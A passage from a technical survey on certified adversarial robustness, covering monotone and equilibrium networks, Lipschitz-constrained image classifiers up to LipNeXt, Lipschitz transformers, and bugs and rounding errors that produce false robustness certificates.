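Chen and colleagues' boosted trees lose almost no performance, but they are monotone in only 6 of 15 features, and an attacker can still change the others. Models constrained to be monotone in every feature lose much more. Networks with non-negative weights also lose more than monotone trees on the same data in both the Twitter and Android experiments, as expected given the limited range of functions such networks can represent.

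Despite these losses, the non-negative filters have an advantage under attack. Appending seven well-chosen words to each message got all the spam in the 2006 collection past the ordinary filter, and four words were enough for 2007. No added words could do this to the non-negative filters. The guarantee does not cover an attacker who can remove malicious features or tamper with the training data.

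### Monotone operators and equilibrium networks

In the second meaning, a function F that maps vectors to vectors of the same length is a monotone operator if

(F(a) − F(b))·(a − b) ≥ 0

for all a and b. It is strongly monotone with constant m if the left side is always at least m‖a − b‖². For a function of one number, being a monotone operator just means never decreasing. In two dimensions the meanings separate. Swapping the coordinates of a vector never lowers an output when an input rises, but it maps (1, −1) to (−1, 1), and the product of the two is −2. A rotation by 90 degrees always gives a product of zero, so it is a monotone operator, yet raising one of its inputs lowers an output.

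Winston and Kolter (2020), in *Monotone operator equilibrium networks*, use this inequality to make sense of a network with a single layer that feeds its output back into itself. Given an input x, the hidden activations z must solve

z = σ(Wz + Ux + b).

The solution z is what an infinitely deep network with the same weights in every layer would converge to, if it converged. A final linear layer turns z into class scores.

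Without a condition on W, the equation may have several solutions or none. For a single neuron with z = ReLU(2z + x), both z = 0 and z = 1 are solutions when x = −1, and there is no solution when x = 1. Winston and Kolter require I − W to be strongly monotone, so that

vᵀ(I − W)v ≥ m‖v‖²

for every vector v and some m > 0. The neuron above fails because 1 − 2 is negative.

The condition allows only one solution. Suppose z and z′ both solve the equation for the same x, and let e = z − z′. The inputs to the activation then differ by We. Since the slope of σ lies between 0 and 1, ‖e‖² ≤ e·We, the same inequality that makes convex potential layers 1-Lipschitz, so eᵀ(I − W)e ≤ 0. But the condition makes this quantity at least m‖e‖², so e is zero. Winston and Kolter also prove that a solution always exists.

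Training never has to check the condition, because they build W as

W = (1 − m)I − AᵀA + B − Bᵀ

from free matrices A and B. Then vᵀ(I − W)v equals m‖v‖² + ‖Av‖², since the skew-symmetric part B − Bᵀ contributes nothing. Every W that satisfies the condition has this form.

Finding the solution takes some care. For z = ReLU(−3z + 4), the solution is z = 1, but repeatedly applying the right side from z = 0 gives 4, 0, 4, 0 and so on. Moving only part of the way at each step fixes this. With ReLU, the damped step is

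z ← ReLU((1 − α)z + α(Wz + Ux + b)),

which converges for any positive α below 2m/‖I − W‖². In the example this limit is ½, and α = ¼ reaches the solution in one step. Winston and Kolter also use a second method that usually needs fewer steps but requires a matrix inverse, which they compute by Fourier transform for convolutions.

### The Lipschitz bound of an equilibrium network

The uniqueness argument also yields a Lipschitz bound. If the input changes by d, the activation's inputs differ by We + Ud, so ‖e‖² ≤ e·(We + Ud). Rearranging and applying the condition gives

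m‖e‖² ≤ eᵀ(I − W)e ≤ e·Ud ≤ ‖e‖ ‖U‖ ‖d‖,

and therefore ‖e‖ ≤ (‖U‖/m)‖d‖. Chirag Pabbaraju and colleagues published this bound in 2021. Multiplying it by the spectral norm of the final layer gives a constant for the margin rule. The designer chooses m, so a larger m directly tightens the bound, but it also restricts W.

For one neuron with z = ReLU(0.5z + x), m is 0.5 and the bound is 2, which is exact because z = 2x for positive x. With more neurons, the bound can be too large, a known problem with bounds for ordinary networks. If W is zero, the equilibrium network is an ordinary network with one hidden layer, m is 1, and the bound is the product of the two layers' spectral norms. For ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), this product is 2, while the true Lipschitz constant is 1.

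Revay, Wang and Manchester (2020), in *Lipschitz-Bounded Equilibrium Networks*, avoid this by bounding the map from input to scores as a whole. They choose a constant γ in advance and require

2Λ − ΛW − WᵀΛ − (1/γ)(W₀ᵀW₀ + ΛUUᵀΛ)

to have only positive eigenvalues, where W₀ is the final layer's matrix and Λ is some diagonal matrix with positive entries. In the toy network, Λ = I satisfies this for every γ above 1, so the bound can come as close as desired to the true constant. As in sandwich layers, a formula turns free parameters into weights that meet the condition automatically.

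Their condition for a unique solution is also weaker. For example, two neurons, one feeding the other with weight 3, form an ordinary two-layer network, which has a unique solution, but Winston and Kolter's condition excludes any such weight of 2 or more. Allowing Λ to rescale the neurons removes this limit. In small image-classification experiments, Revay and colleagues found that their certified Lipschitz bounds were close to the steepest changes an attack could produce, and that the networks withstood attacks better with little loss of accuracy on unaltered images.

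Both bounds are for the ℓ2 norm. Converting the bound of Pabbaraju and colleagues to ℓ∞ makes it much looser. *Semialgebraic Representation of Monotone Deep Equilibrium Models and Applications to Certification* (2021) obtains consistently tighter bounds in both norms by analyzing the trained network directly.

Equilibrium networks have a source of error that ordinary layers don't, because their solver stops when successive steps nearly agree and returns an approximate solution. A rigorous certificate must subtract the resulting error from the margin. Rounding the weights to save memory, which *Quantization Robustness of Monotone Operator Equilibrium Networks* (2026) studies, also affects the guarantee. If rounding changes W by a matrix of spectral norm r, the constant m can fall by as much as r. With m = 1 and r = 0.2, the equation still has a unique solution, but the bound ‖U‖/m can grow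 by up to 25% even if U stays the same.

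## Lipschitz networks at ImageNet scale: from GloRo to LipNeXt, 2021 to 2026

LiResNet is the non-orthogonal network that certified more ImageNet photographs than adaptive orthogonal convolutions. It came out of research at Carnegie Mellon University that began in 2021 with a new way of training ordinary layers.

### An extra class for uncertified inputs

Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, left the weights unconstrained and gave the network one more output, written ⊥, which stands for "not certified". Its score is

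(score of the runner-up) + √2 · Lε,

where ε is the radius to certify and L is the current upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant. If the predicted class still scores higher than ⊥, its margin exceeds √2 · Lε, and the margin rule certifies the prediction. Suppose the top two scores are 2.0 and 1.5 and ε is 36/255. With L = 2, ⊥ scores 1.90 and the prediction is certified. With L = 3, ⊥ scores 2.10 and wins.

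These networks, called GloRo Nets, can train with ordinary cross-entropy. No training image has the label ⊥, so the loss is low only when the correct class outscores both ⊥ and the other classes. This rewards wide margins and a small L. Lipschitz-margin training does the same by raising the score of every wrong class.

The extra class also guarantees that a GloRo Net built for radius ε/2 never gives different real labels to any two possible inputs within ε of each other. If it did, their midpoint would lie in both certified balls and so would have both labels, which is impossible.

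L is a single bound for the whole input space. Several earlier methods computed a separate local bound around each image, because a network may be much flatter near the data than elsewhere. Leino and colleagues proved that if local bounds certify a finite set of points at radius ε, there is a function that a global bound certifies at the same points and radius. Any two of these points with different labels must be more than 2ε apart. The function gives each location the label of its nearest point, and its score is the distance to the nearest place where this label changes. This score is 1-Lipschitz everywhere and exceeds ε at every point of the set, so the global bound certifies them all. The proof doesn't show that training can find such a function.

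Training made the global bound much tighter. On CIFAR-10, the product of spectral norms was more than ten million for an ordinary network and 15.8 for a GloRo Net. The steepest slope found by searching the GloRo Net was 11.0, so its bound was at most about 1.4 times too large.

The GloRo Net reached 77.0% clean accuracy and 58.4% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255. Leino and colleagues compared this with 51.3% certified accuracy for a method based on local bounds, but the large BCOP network of 2019 had already certified 58.26%. GloRo's clean accuracy was about five points higher than BCOP's, and its method was simpler. L needs to be computed only once after training, and certifying the whole test set then took 0.4 seconds, compared with 5.8 seconds for the local method, 42 minutes for the dual bound of Wong and colleagues, and more than ten hours for randomized smoothing.

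### Residual blocks with a tight bound

Making these networks deeper required skip connections, which are hard to bound tightly. An ordinary residual block computes x + g(x), where g contains several layers and activations. The usual bound on the block's Lipschitz constant is 1 plus the constant of g. If g(x) = −x/2, the block halves its input, but the bound is 1.5, three times the true constant of 0.5, and this excess multiplies from block to block.

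In 2023, Kai Hu and colleagues introduced LiResNet, whose blocks avoid the problem by using a single convolution for g and applying the activation only after the sum. The sum x + conv(x) is then one convolution, whose spectral norm can be estimated directly. This design gave the first deterministic certificates on ImageNet, with 45.6% clean accuracy and 35.0% certified accuracy at 36/255.

The same work replaced the GloRo loss with efficient margin maximization (EMMA). In the GloRo loss, the score of ⊥ depends only on the strongest wrong class, but an ImageNet photograph has 999 wrong classes, and many of them may be close. EMMA raises the score of each wrong class by its own offset, which changes during training, before computing the cross-entropy. One training step can therefore push many wrong classes away. Brau and colleagues describe the loss as enforcing the large radius for classes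 that are actually close, rather than uniformly for every class.

LiResNet stopped improving at about a dozen blocks and 512 channels, even though it still could not fit all the CIFAR-10 training images. In *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness*, Hu, Leino and colleagues (2024) suspected that small overestimates in the layers' Lipschitz bounds were compounding, so each added block made the network flatter than necessary. They kept the 12 blocks and added eight dense layers of 2,048 neurons at the end, using the Cholesky method to make them orthogonal. With generated images added to the training data, the ImageNet results rose to 49.0% and 38.3%.

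### Logit annealing

The networks still had too little capacity to give every image a large margin, so the loss had to determine which images got one. In 2022, Sahil Singla and colleagues had added a term to the cross-entropy that rewards each correctly classified image in proportion to its margin. The same increase in margin therefore earns the same reward whether an image is already certified or narrowly misses certification.

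Lai and colleagues designed BRONet, a network of block reflector layers, together with a loss that withdraws this reward. Their logit annealing loss computes the correct class's probability p with an offset and a temperature T, like the loss that Prach and Lampert use for AOL networks, but multiplies the cross-entropy by an additional factor:

−T(1 − p)^β ln p.

The factor (1 − p)^β shrinks quickly as p approaches 1. With T = 1 and β = 2, raising p from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers the loss from 0.173 to 0.001. Ordinary cross-entropy falls only from 0.69 to 0.11, so widening the margin further can still reduce it by more.

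A theorem in the paper is meant to explain why networks can't achieve wide margins on all images. It gives a lower bound on the margin loss, and this bound is high when the network class has low Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well the class can fit random labels. The paper's upper bound on this complexity is the Lipschitz constant times the average length of an input, divided by the target margin. But a CIFAR-10 image has a length of nearly 30 when pixel values run from 0 to 1, so the upper bound is about 30 for a 1-Lipschitz network and a margin of 1. Since the complexity can never exceed 1 anyway, the theorem doesn't establish a limit for realistic margins.

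The measurements are more convincing. On CIFAR-100, the median certified radius was 0.258 with cross-entropy, 0.275 with the margin reward and 0.284 with logit annealing. The radii also varied less with logit annealing than with the margin reward, as expected if capacity moves from images with very large radii to the rest.

On ImageNet, Lai and colleagues changed LiResNet one component at a time.

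| Network | Clean accuracy | Certified, 36/255 | Certified, 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 47.3% | 35.3% | 16.9% |
| + logit annealing | 47.8% | 36.6% | 18.7% |
| + ℓ2 pooling | 48.8% | 37.1% | 18.8% |
| + block reflector layers (BRONet) | 49.3% | 37.6% | 19.6% |

The loss added more certified accuracy than the new layer did, but it does not always help. In a medium-sized BRONet on CIFAR-10, it raised certified accuracy from 68.9% to 69.7% at a radius of 36/255 but lowered it from 42.7% to 40.7% at 108/255.

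### LipNeXt: moving along the orthogonal matrices

All these networks had fewer than 100 million parameters. LipNeXt, which Hu and colleagues presented in 2026, has up to two billion. The optimizer keeps its large weight matrices orthogonal, so the forward pass doesn't have to compute them from free parameters.

The orthogonal matrices of a given size form a curved surface in the space of all matrices. An ordinary gradient step follows a straight line, so it leaves the surface. Parseval networks then move the weights back toward the surface, but not exactly onto it. Cayley and similar layers train free parameters and map them onto the surface, which requires evaluating the map and differentiating through it at every step. Manifold optimization instead updates the weights along the surface.

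Let X be an orthogonal matrix and G the gradient of the loss with respect to its entries. The update first computes

S = ½(XᵀG − GᵀX),

which is skew-symmetric, and then replaces X with X · exp(−ηS), where η is the step size. The exponential is orthogonal, as in SOC layers, and so is its product with X. For small η, the change in X is close to −ηXS, which is the part of the ordinary gradient step that runs along the surface. In two dimensions, the update simply rotates X by a small angle.

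LipNeXt combines this with Adam, a standard optimizer that rescales each step using running averages of past gradients. (The algorithm printed in the paper leaves out the step that makes the update skew-symmetric. Without it, the exponential would generally not be orthogonal. The formula in the paper's text includes it.)

### A short exponential and two stabilizers

Computing a matrix exponential exactly at every step would take too long. SOC layers also use a truncated series, but they exponentiate the weights, so they need up to 12 terms. LipNeXt exponentiates only the change in the weights, and large models train with small steps. A few terms are therefore enough, and the number depends on the Frobenius norm of the update, the square root of the sum of its squared entries:

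| Frobenius norm of the update A | Approximation |
|---|---|
| below 0.05 | I + A + A²/2 |
| 0.05 to 0.25 | adds A³/6 |
| 0.25 to 1 | adds A⁴/24 |
| 1 or more | full exponential |

At a norm of 0.05, the shortest version can stretch a vector by about two parts in ten million. This error is harmless in one step but can add up over a long training run. At the end of each epoch, LipNeXt therefore computes the singular value decomposition X = UΣVᵀ and replaces X with UVᵀ, the nearest orthogonal matrix. This resets every singular value to 1, apart from rounding.

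The second stabilizer adapts Lookahead, a technique that every few steps resets the weights to the midpoint between their current and earlier values. The entry-by-entry average of two orthogonal matrices is usually not orthogonal. The average of the identity and a 90-degree rotation, for example, shrinks every vector to 71% of its length. LipNeXt instead adds up the skew-symmetric updates made since the earlier version, halves the sum, and applies the exponential of the result to the earlier matrix. In the example, this gives a 45-degree rotation.

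### Shifts in place of convolutions

These updates work on matrices, and Brau and colleagues know of no equivalent for convolution kernels. LipNeXt therefore needs another way to combine information from different pixels. Hu and colleagues follow a pattern from recent image models, in which a simple operation mixes positions and large matrices mix channels.

The simple operation shifts a quarter of the channels by one pixel, one sixteenth each up, down, left and right, and leaves the rest in place. Values that leave the image on one side reappear on the other. This only rearranges numbers, so it preserves the ℓ2 norm exactly, and it has no weights to train.

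If X holds the features, each LipNeXt block computes

σ(M Rᵀ · shift(R(X + p)) + b),

where R and M are orthogonal matrices that mix the channels at each pixel, σ is the activation and b is a constant. The trainable array p adds one number to all channels at a given position, which tells later layers where they are in the image. Adding constants doesn't change distances. Multiplying by R before the shift and by Rᵀ after it means that training can choose which combinations of channels move.

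The combination of R, shift and Rᵀ is mathematically an orthogonal convolution with a plus-shaped kernel, although Hu and colleagues call the network convolution-free. Each of the kernel's five positions holds a projector, which picks out the channel combinations that move in one direction or stay in place. BCOP builds its kernels from the same kind of piece, but with two positions instead of five. Both methods fix the ranks of the projectors before training. LipNeXt sets them to one sixteenth of the channels for each neighbor and three quarters for the center. LipNeXt is faster to train because it doesn't assemble the kernel.

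### A theorem about shifts, and where it fails

Hu and colleagues justify the design by stating that a single-channel convolution with circular padding preserves the norm only if its kernel has exactly one nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution shifts its input and may also flip the sign.

The theorem is false as stated. On a ring of three pixels, the kernel (1/3, −2/3, −2/3) subtracts twice the average from every pixel. This flips the sign of the signal's constant part and leaves the rest unchanged, so the norm stays the same even though all three entries are nonzero. The Cayley transform on a ring of four pixels, worked out earlier, is another counterexample, with entries of ½ and −½.

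The error is near the end of the proof. Preserving the norm implies that the squares of the entries sum to 1 and that the entries sum to 1 or −1. The proof then applies the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality and assumes, without giving a reason, that the two sides are equal. Equality would force all nonzero entries to be the same, and the two conditions would then allow only one nonzero entry. The kernel above meets both conditions with unequal nonzero entries.

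The conclusion is nevertheless correct when a k × k kernel acts on an image at least 2k − 1 pixels wide and high. If a convolution preserves the norm, the entry-by-entry products of its kernel with any shifted copy of itself must sum to zero. When a one-dimensional kernel has more than one nonzero entry, the copy can be shifted so that the first nonzero entry of one overlaps the last of the other, and no other nonzero entries overlap. The sum is then a single nonzero product, so the kernel cannot preserve the norm. On a narrower image, the copy can wrap around the edge and other products can cancel this one. The argument extends to two dimensions by ordering the entries row by row.

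One-pixel shifts correspond to k = 3, so the theorem holds for any feature map at least five pixels wide and high. The counterexamples therefore don't affect LipNeXt's certificates, which rely only on shifts preserving the norm.

### The β-Abs activation and ℓ2 pooling

LipNeXt's activation, β-Abs, takes the absolute value of a fraction β of the channels and leaves the others unchanged. It is 1-Lipschitz and preserves gradients. With β = ½, it is equivalent to MaxMin up to a rotation. Take the pair (1, 3). Rotating it by 45 degrees gives the difference and the sum of the two numbers, each divided by √2:

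(−2/√2, 4/√2).

Taking the absolute value of the first entry and rotating back gives (3, 1), the maximum and the minimum. The orthogonal matrices around the activation can absorb both rotations, so the two activations can express the same functions. Changing β makes the network more or less nonlinear, which MaxMin doesn't allow.

After the last block, the network reduces each channel to its L2 norm over all positions. By the triangle inequality, this norm changes by no more than the norm of the change in the channel, so the pooling is 1-Lipschitz. Averaging would erase any pattern whose values cancel, such as a checkerboard of 1s and −1s, and so would lose margin.

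Hu and colleagues tested these choices on CIFAR-10 with a network of 32 blocks and 2,048 channels.

| Change to LipNeXt | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy, 36/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0% | 73.2% |
| No shifts | 62.2% | 53.6% |
| Shift every channel | 79.0% | 67.4% |
| No position array p | 84.3% | 72.1% |
| Zero padding instead of circular | 84.6% | 72.6% |
| MaxMin instead of β-Abs with β = 0.75 | 84.4% | 72.7% |
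| Absolute value of every channel | 84.3% | 72.5% |
| No return to the nearest orthogonal matrix | 84.8% | 72.3% |
| No Lookahead | 84.4% | 72.4% |

Only changes to the shifts have a large effect. Without shifts, each block processes every position separately. Shifting every channel also lowers accuracy, and Hu and colleagues suspect that this discards information about where features were. Each of the other changes lowers accuracy by about one point or less, and the paper doesn't report variation between repeated runs, so their ranking means little. The effect of padding depends on the position array. Without the array, zero padding does slightly better than circular padding (72.4% certified accuracy against 72.1%), apparently because the zeros mark the edges of the image.

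### Results on ImageNet

Each result in the table gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy. LipNeXt was trained separately for each radius, with a maximum training radius 1.5 times the test radius.

| Network | Parameters | Generated training images | Radius 36/255 | Radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | no | 45.6 / 35.0 | 18.8 / 14.2 |
| LiResNet with dense layers | 83 million | yes | 49.0 / 38.3 | – |
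| BRONet | 86 million | no | 49.3 / 37.6 | – |
| BRONet | 86 million | yes | 52.3 / 40.7 | – |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | no | 55.9 / 40.3 | 40.2 / 21.1 |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | no | 57.0 / 41.2 | 41.0 / 22.4 |

At radius 1, the larger LipNeXt has a certified accuracy eight points higher than LiResNet's and more than twice its clean accuracy. Randomized smoothing with diffusion denoising is still far ahead at this radius, at 52.4%, though its certificates are probabilistic. At 36/255, LipNeXt beats the best BRONet by only half a point of certified accuracy, with about 23 times as many parameters. Its clean accuracy is nearly five points higher, without the use of generated images.

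A model this large is practical to train because training consists mostly of matrix multiplications, which graphics processors carry out quickly in 16-bit arithmetic. On eight H100 processors, an epoch took 8.9 minutes for the one-billion-parameter LipNeXt and 10.5 minutes for BRONet, which has to work with complex numbers. LiResNet took 5.3 minutes in 32-bit arithmetic and sometimes overflowed in 16-bit.

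To see how accuracy depends on size, Hu and colleagues trained networks on 400 of the ImageNet classes and certified them at radius 1. In each half of the table, each network has about twice as many parameters as the one in the row above.

| Channels, with 32 blocks | Clean / certified | Blocks, with 2,048 channels | Clean / certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 40.5 / 22.9 | 8 | 30.7 / 22.4 |
| 1,456 | 43.5 / 24.5 | 16 | 43.5 / 24.7 |
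| 2,048 | 45.8 / 26.2 | 32 | 45.8 / 26.2 |
| 2,896 | 48.5 / 28.2 | 64 | 47.0 / 26.9 |
| 4,096 | 51.7 / 30.0 | 128 | 47.5 / 26.8 |

Each doubling of the network's width adds 1.6 to 2.0 points of certified accuracy, with no sign of leveling off. Extra depth helps less each time and stops helping at 64 blocks. At a fixed total of one billion parameters, 32 blocks worked best. On CIFAR-10, which has far fewer images, enlarging the network further raised clean accuracy but lowered certified accuracy until Hu and colleagues added generated images.

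### Why attention has no Lipschitz constant

Most of the largest neural networks are transformers, which use attention to combine information from different positions. A transformer represents its input as a sequence of vectors called tokens, each representing a piece of the input such as a word or an image patch. For each token, an attention layer computes a score for every token, turns the scores into weights with softmax, and returns the weighted average of the tokens. In standard attention, the score is the dot product of the two tokens after each is multiplied by a trained matrix.

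In 2021, Hyunjik Kim and colleagues proved that such a layer has no finite Lipschitz constant. An example with single numbers as tokens shows why. Let the tokens be 0, t and −t, let every trained matrix be 1, and look at the output for the first token. All three scores are 0, so the weights are equal and the output is 0. If the first token moves to a small value δ, the scores of the other two become δt and −δt. The weights tilt toward t, and the output becomes approximately

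δ(1 + 2t²)/3.

The slope is 67 for t = 10 and 6,667 for t = 100. The tokens appear in both the weights and the values being averaged, and the slope grows with the square of their size, so no constant bounds it for all inputs. If the tokens stay within a fixed range, the slope is bounded, but the bound may be very large.

Kim and colleagues replaced the dot product with the negative squared distance between the two transformed tokens. With this change, the distant tokens in the example get almost no weight, and the slope at t = 10 falls to about 1. This version is Lipschitz, but its bound gets worse as the sequence gets longer. Also in 2021, another group rescaled the scores during training.

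LipsFormer (2023) modifies every problematic part of a transformer to control its Lipschitz constant. It computes attention scores with a scaled cosine similarity, scales down the residual branches, and replaces layer normalization, which divides by the spread of a token's entries and so can amplify a change without limit as that spread approaches zero. But LipsFormer does not constrain the weight matrices during training, so its Lipschitz bound can keep growing.

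A simpler substitute is to mix positions with a trained matrix that doesn't depend on the input. The operation is then linear, so its spectral norm can be computed. Hu and colleagues considered such a layer for LiResNet in 2024. LipNeXt goes further by mixing positions with shifts, which have no weights.

Transformers can still be expressive under a Lipschitz limit. *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) proves that a family of 1-Lipschitz transformers can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function of a query token and its context on a closed and bounded domain.

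### Language models under an enforced bound

In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) trained language models while keeping the norm of each weight matrix below a limit. They modified attention and the residual connections so that each had a finite Lipschitz constant, then combined the constants of all the parts into one bound for the whole network. They measured size by the root mean square of the entries, so their bounds are not directly comparable with the ℓ2 constants of image classifiers.

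The choice of optimizer made a large difference. An optimizer called Muon produces updates whose spectral norm is at most the learning rate η. If weight decay also shrinks the weights by a factor of 1 − λη at each step, a matrix of norm w can grow to at most

w(1 − λη) + η.

This equals w when w = 1/λ, so a matrix that starts below that norm can never exceed it. The optimizer AdamW does not guarantee this, because it does not control the spectral norm of its updates. In 2,400 training runs on CIFAR-10 and on Shakespeare's text, Muon reached lower loss than AdamW, with lower Lipschitz bounds.

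Newhouse and colleagues also developed a method that lowers only the singular values that are too large, whereas spectral normalization shrinks all of them in proportion. The method applies the polynomial x − αx³ to every singular value and then x + αx³ to the result. Small values hardly change, while values near the limit fall by enough to offset the next update.

Newhouse and colleagues trained a model with two million parameters and a Lipschitz bound below 2 that predicted Shakespeare's text with 60% accuracy. On ordinary internet text, a model with 145 million parameters and a bound below 10 reached 21.2% accuracy, compared with 39.4% for an unconstrained model. They matched the unconstrained model's accuracy only by relaxing the norm limits until the overall bound rose to 10²⁶⁴.

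A Lipschitz bound of 10²⁶⁴ certifies nothing and is a poor guide to how the model behaves. On one batch of text, the largest activation in the model with that bound was 160, compared with 148,480 in the unconstrained model. The constrained models also trained without layer normalization and other common stabilizers. As in ordinary image networks, bounding the parts separately and combining the results overestimates the true Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, and consider Lipschitz transformers more useful for stable training than for certification.

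Distance in a space of real numbers also suits text poorly, because an attacker replaces, inserts or deletes characters or words. Elias Abad Rocamora and colleagues instead measure distance by the number of edits and bound how much those edits can change each layer's output. One forward pass then certifies how many edits a text classifier can withstand.

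## When a certificate is wrong or beside the point

The certificates described so far are theorems about real numbers, but computers run networks in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a fixed number of digits and rounds off the rest. A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant binary digits, so 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴, and subtracting 2²⁴ then gives 0 instead of 1. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, points out that rounding can make the network's scores differ from those in the theorem, and can also make the certifier miscalculate the Lipschitz constant or the radius. Certifiers can also contain ordinary bugs.

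### Three flaws in the GloRo code

In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) found three ways to obtain false certificates from the code that Leino and colleagues published for GloRo Nets, the networks with an extra output for uncertified inputs.

The most damaging flaw is in the calculation of spectral norms. The code uses power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by MᵀM, where M is the weight matrix, and divides the result by its length. The code adds 10⁻⁹ to the length to avoid dividing by zero, which is harmless unless the length is tiny. If a layer's only weight is 0.00001, the first multiplication gives a vector of length 10⁻¹⁰, a tenth of the added constant. The vector then shrinks each round when its length should stay at 1. For this layer, the code returned a norm of 0.0000094, about 6% too low.

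An attacker can make the error much larger. Tobler and colleagues trained an ordinary MNIST network with 98.45% clean accuracy, then repeatedly halved the weights of the second-to-last layer and doubled those of the last. These changes cancel out, leaving the predictions and the true Lipschitz constant practically the same. But the code's estimate for the shrinking layer fell much faster than the true value. The code gave a certified accuracy of 98.42% at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58, although the researchers found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the certified images. Anyone could publish such a model with a false claim of robustness.

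The second flaw is that the code mishandles ties. When it computes the score of the extra class, it should leave out only the top class, but it also leaves out every class tied with the top one. If all the classes tie, none remain, and the code certifies the input at every radius. Such an input usually lies on a decision boundary, where the true radius is zero. A gradient search found such inputs for networks trained on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10.

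Only the third flaw comes from rounding. With weights near 10⁻³⁸, close to the smallest numbers that 32-bit arithmetic handles at full precision, the code computed Lipschitz constants of exactly 0 and certified everything.

### Power iteration and Gram iteration

Correcting the division would not make power iteration safe, because its estimate would still approach the spectral norm from below. The estimate may never reach the norm if the starting vector is perpendicular to the direction that M stretches most.

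Gram iteration, which Blaise Delattre and colleagues introduced in *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration* (2023), approaches the norm from above. It starts with the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all the squared singular values, which cannot be smaller than the largest singular value. Each round replaces the matrix M by MᵀM, which squares every singular value. After k rounds, the method computes the Frobenius norm and takes k square roots, which gives

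(Σ sᵢᵖ)^(1/p), with p = 2^(k+1),

where the sᵢ are the singular values of the original matrix. As p grows, the largest singular value dominates the sum, so the bound falls quickly toward the norm but never below it.

Suppose a matrix stretches one direction by 2 and a perpendicular direction by 1, so its spectral norm is 2. Power iteration starts with a vector halfway between the two.

| Rounds | Power iteration | Gram iteration |
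|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.581 | 2.236 |
| 1 | 1.955 | 2.031 |
| 2 | 1.997 | 2.001 |

If power iteration stops with an estimate 1% too low in each of ten layers, the certified radius is about 11% too large. Stopping Gram iteration early only makes the radius smaller than necessary. The matrices in Gram iteration grow so fast that programs must rescale them after each round. *Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers with Circular and Zero Paddings* (2024) stresses that the program has to undo this rescaling at the end, or the result is no longer an upper bound.

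### A certifier with a machine-checked proof

Tobler and colleagues wrote a certifier in Dafny, a programming language whose verifier checks code against a mathematical specification. Their specification requires that whenever the program certifies an output, every input within the radius gets the same class. This rules out all three flaws. The program uses Gram iteration and computes with exact fractions instead of floating-point numbers. To keep the fractions short, it cuts each matrix entry to 16 decimal places after every iteration and adds a bound on the resulting error.

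Exact fractions make the calculation slow. Computing the Lipschitz constants on a laptop took 17 minutes for an MNIST network and 19 hours for a CIFAR-10 network. This computation runs once per model, and each certificate then takes about 8 milliseconds. Certified accuracy was 95.40% on MNIST at a radius of 0.3 and 35.95% on CIFAR-10 at 0.141, which is 0.01 and 0.22 percentage points below the results from the GloRo code on the same networks. The certifier handles only fully connected ReLU networks without constant terms, a design that reached just 57.7% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10.

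Murray later ran Gram iteration in 64-bit arithmetic with a proven bound on the rounding error. This cut the CIFAR-10 calculation to 19.5 seconds and gave almost identical constants.

### Rounding inside the network

The Dafny proof still assumes that the network itself computes with real numbers. Lipschitz bounds usually overestimate how fast the scores change, but Murray found that this slack doesn't always absorb the network's rounding errors. A search produced false certificates for all three of Tobler and colleagues' networks, but only at radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. At the standard radii, a search around the certified test images found none.

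An attacker who controls the weights can use rounding error to produce false certificates. Murray added 1,000,000 to every neuron in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network and made the output layer subtract the effect. In real arithmetic the two changes almost cancel. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding such a large number to a small one loses the small one's last digits, and the subtraction cannot restore them. Clean accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the verified certifier still certified 9,549 test images. For 24 of them, Murray found an image within the certified radius that the network labels differently. A similar change to the CIFAR-10 network produced 370 false certificates, 7.9% of those issued.

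A larger Lipschitz constant cannot solve the problem, because rounding can make the output jump between two inputs however close they are. Murray's solution is to require, for every rival class,

lead of the predicted class > Lε + E,

where L bounds how fast this lead can change, and E bounds the rounding errors at the input and everywhere else in the ball. The basic version derives E from worst-case estimates. A second version also runs the network in 64-bit arithmetic and measures how large the numbers and errors really are, which makes E smaller. The table shows certified accuracy for 32-bit networks.

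| Network and ℓ2 radius | Ignoring the network's rounding | Worst-case E | Measured E |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.31% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.25 | 79.54% | 78.47% | 79.08% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.141 | 35.95% | 16.96% | 27.52% |

The CIFAR-10 classifier lost the most because E grows with the length of the input, while Lε grows with the radius. Its inputs are about 207 times as long as the radius. A handwriting classifier with the same architecture lost less than one point, as its inputs are only 35 times as long as the radius. The new check rejected every false certificate from Murray's searches. A proof assistant verified the theory behind the check, but not the program.

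### A constant of 1 in 16 bits

At 16-bit precision, Murray's check certified nothing. Hu and colleagues trained LipNeXt in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with eight significant binary digits. An orthogonal matrix has a spectral norm of exactly 1, but rounding its entries to this format can change each one by up to 0.4%. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, the Frobenius norm of the errors could reach 0.25, so this simple argument guarantees only a spectral norm below 1.25. In practice, rounding errors mostly cancel and would raise the norm far less, but a certificate requires a proven bound.

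Rounding errors from training can be corrected by computing an upper bound on the norms of the finished weights and using the result in place of 1. Rounding while the network runs is harder to correct because it changes the scores. Brau and colleagues also warn that whether the constant is valid depends on the arithmetic of the whole pipeline. Many processors multiply 16-bit numbers but add the products in 32 bits, and Murray expects that analyzing this mixed arithmetic could make certification possible at low precision.

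### False certificates from other methods

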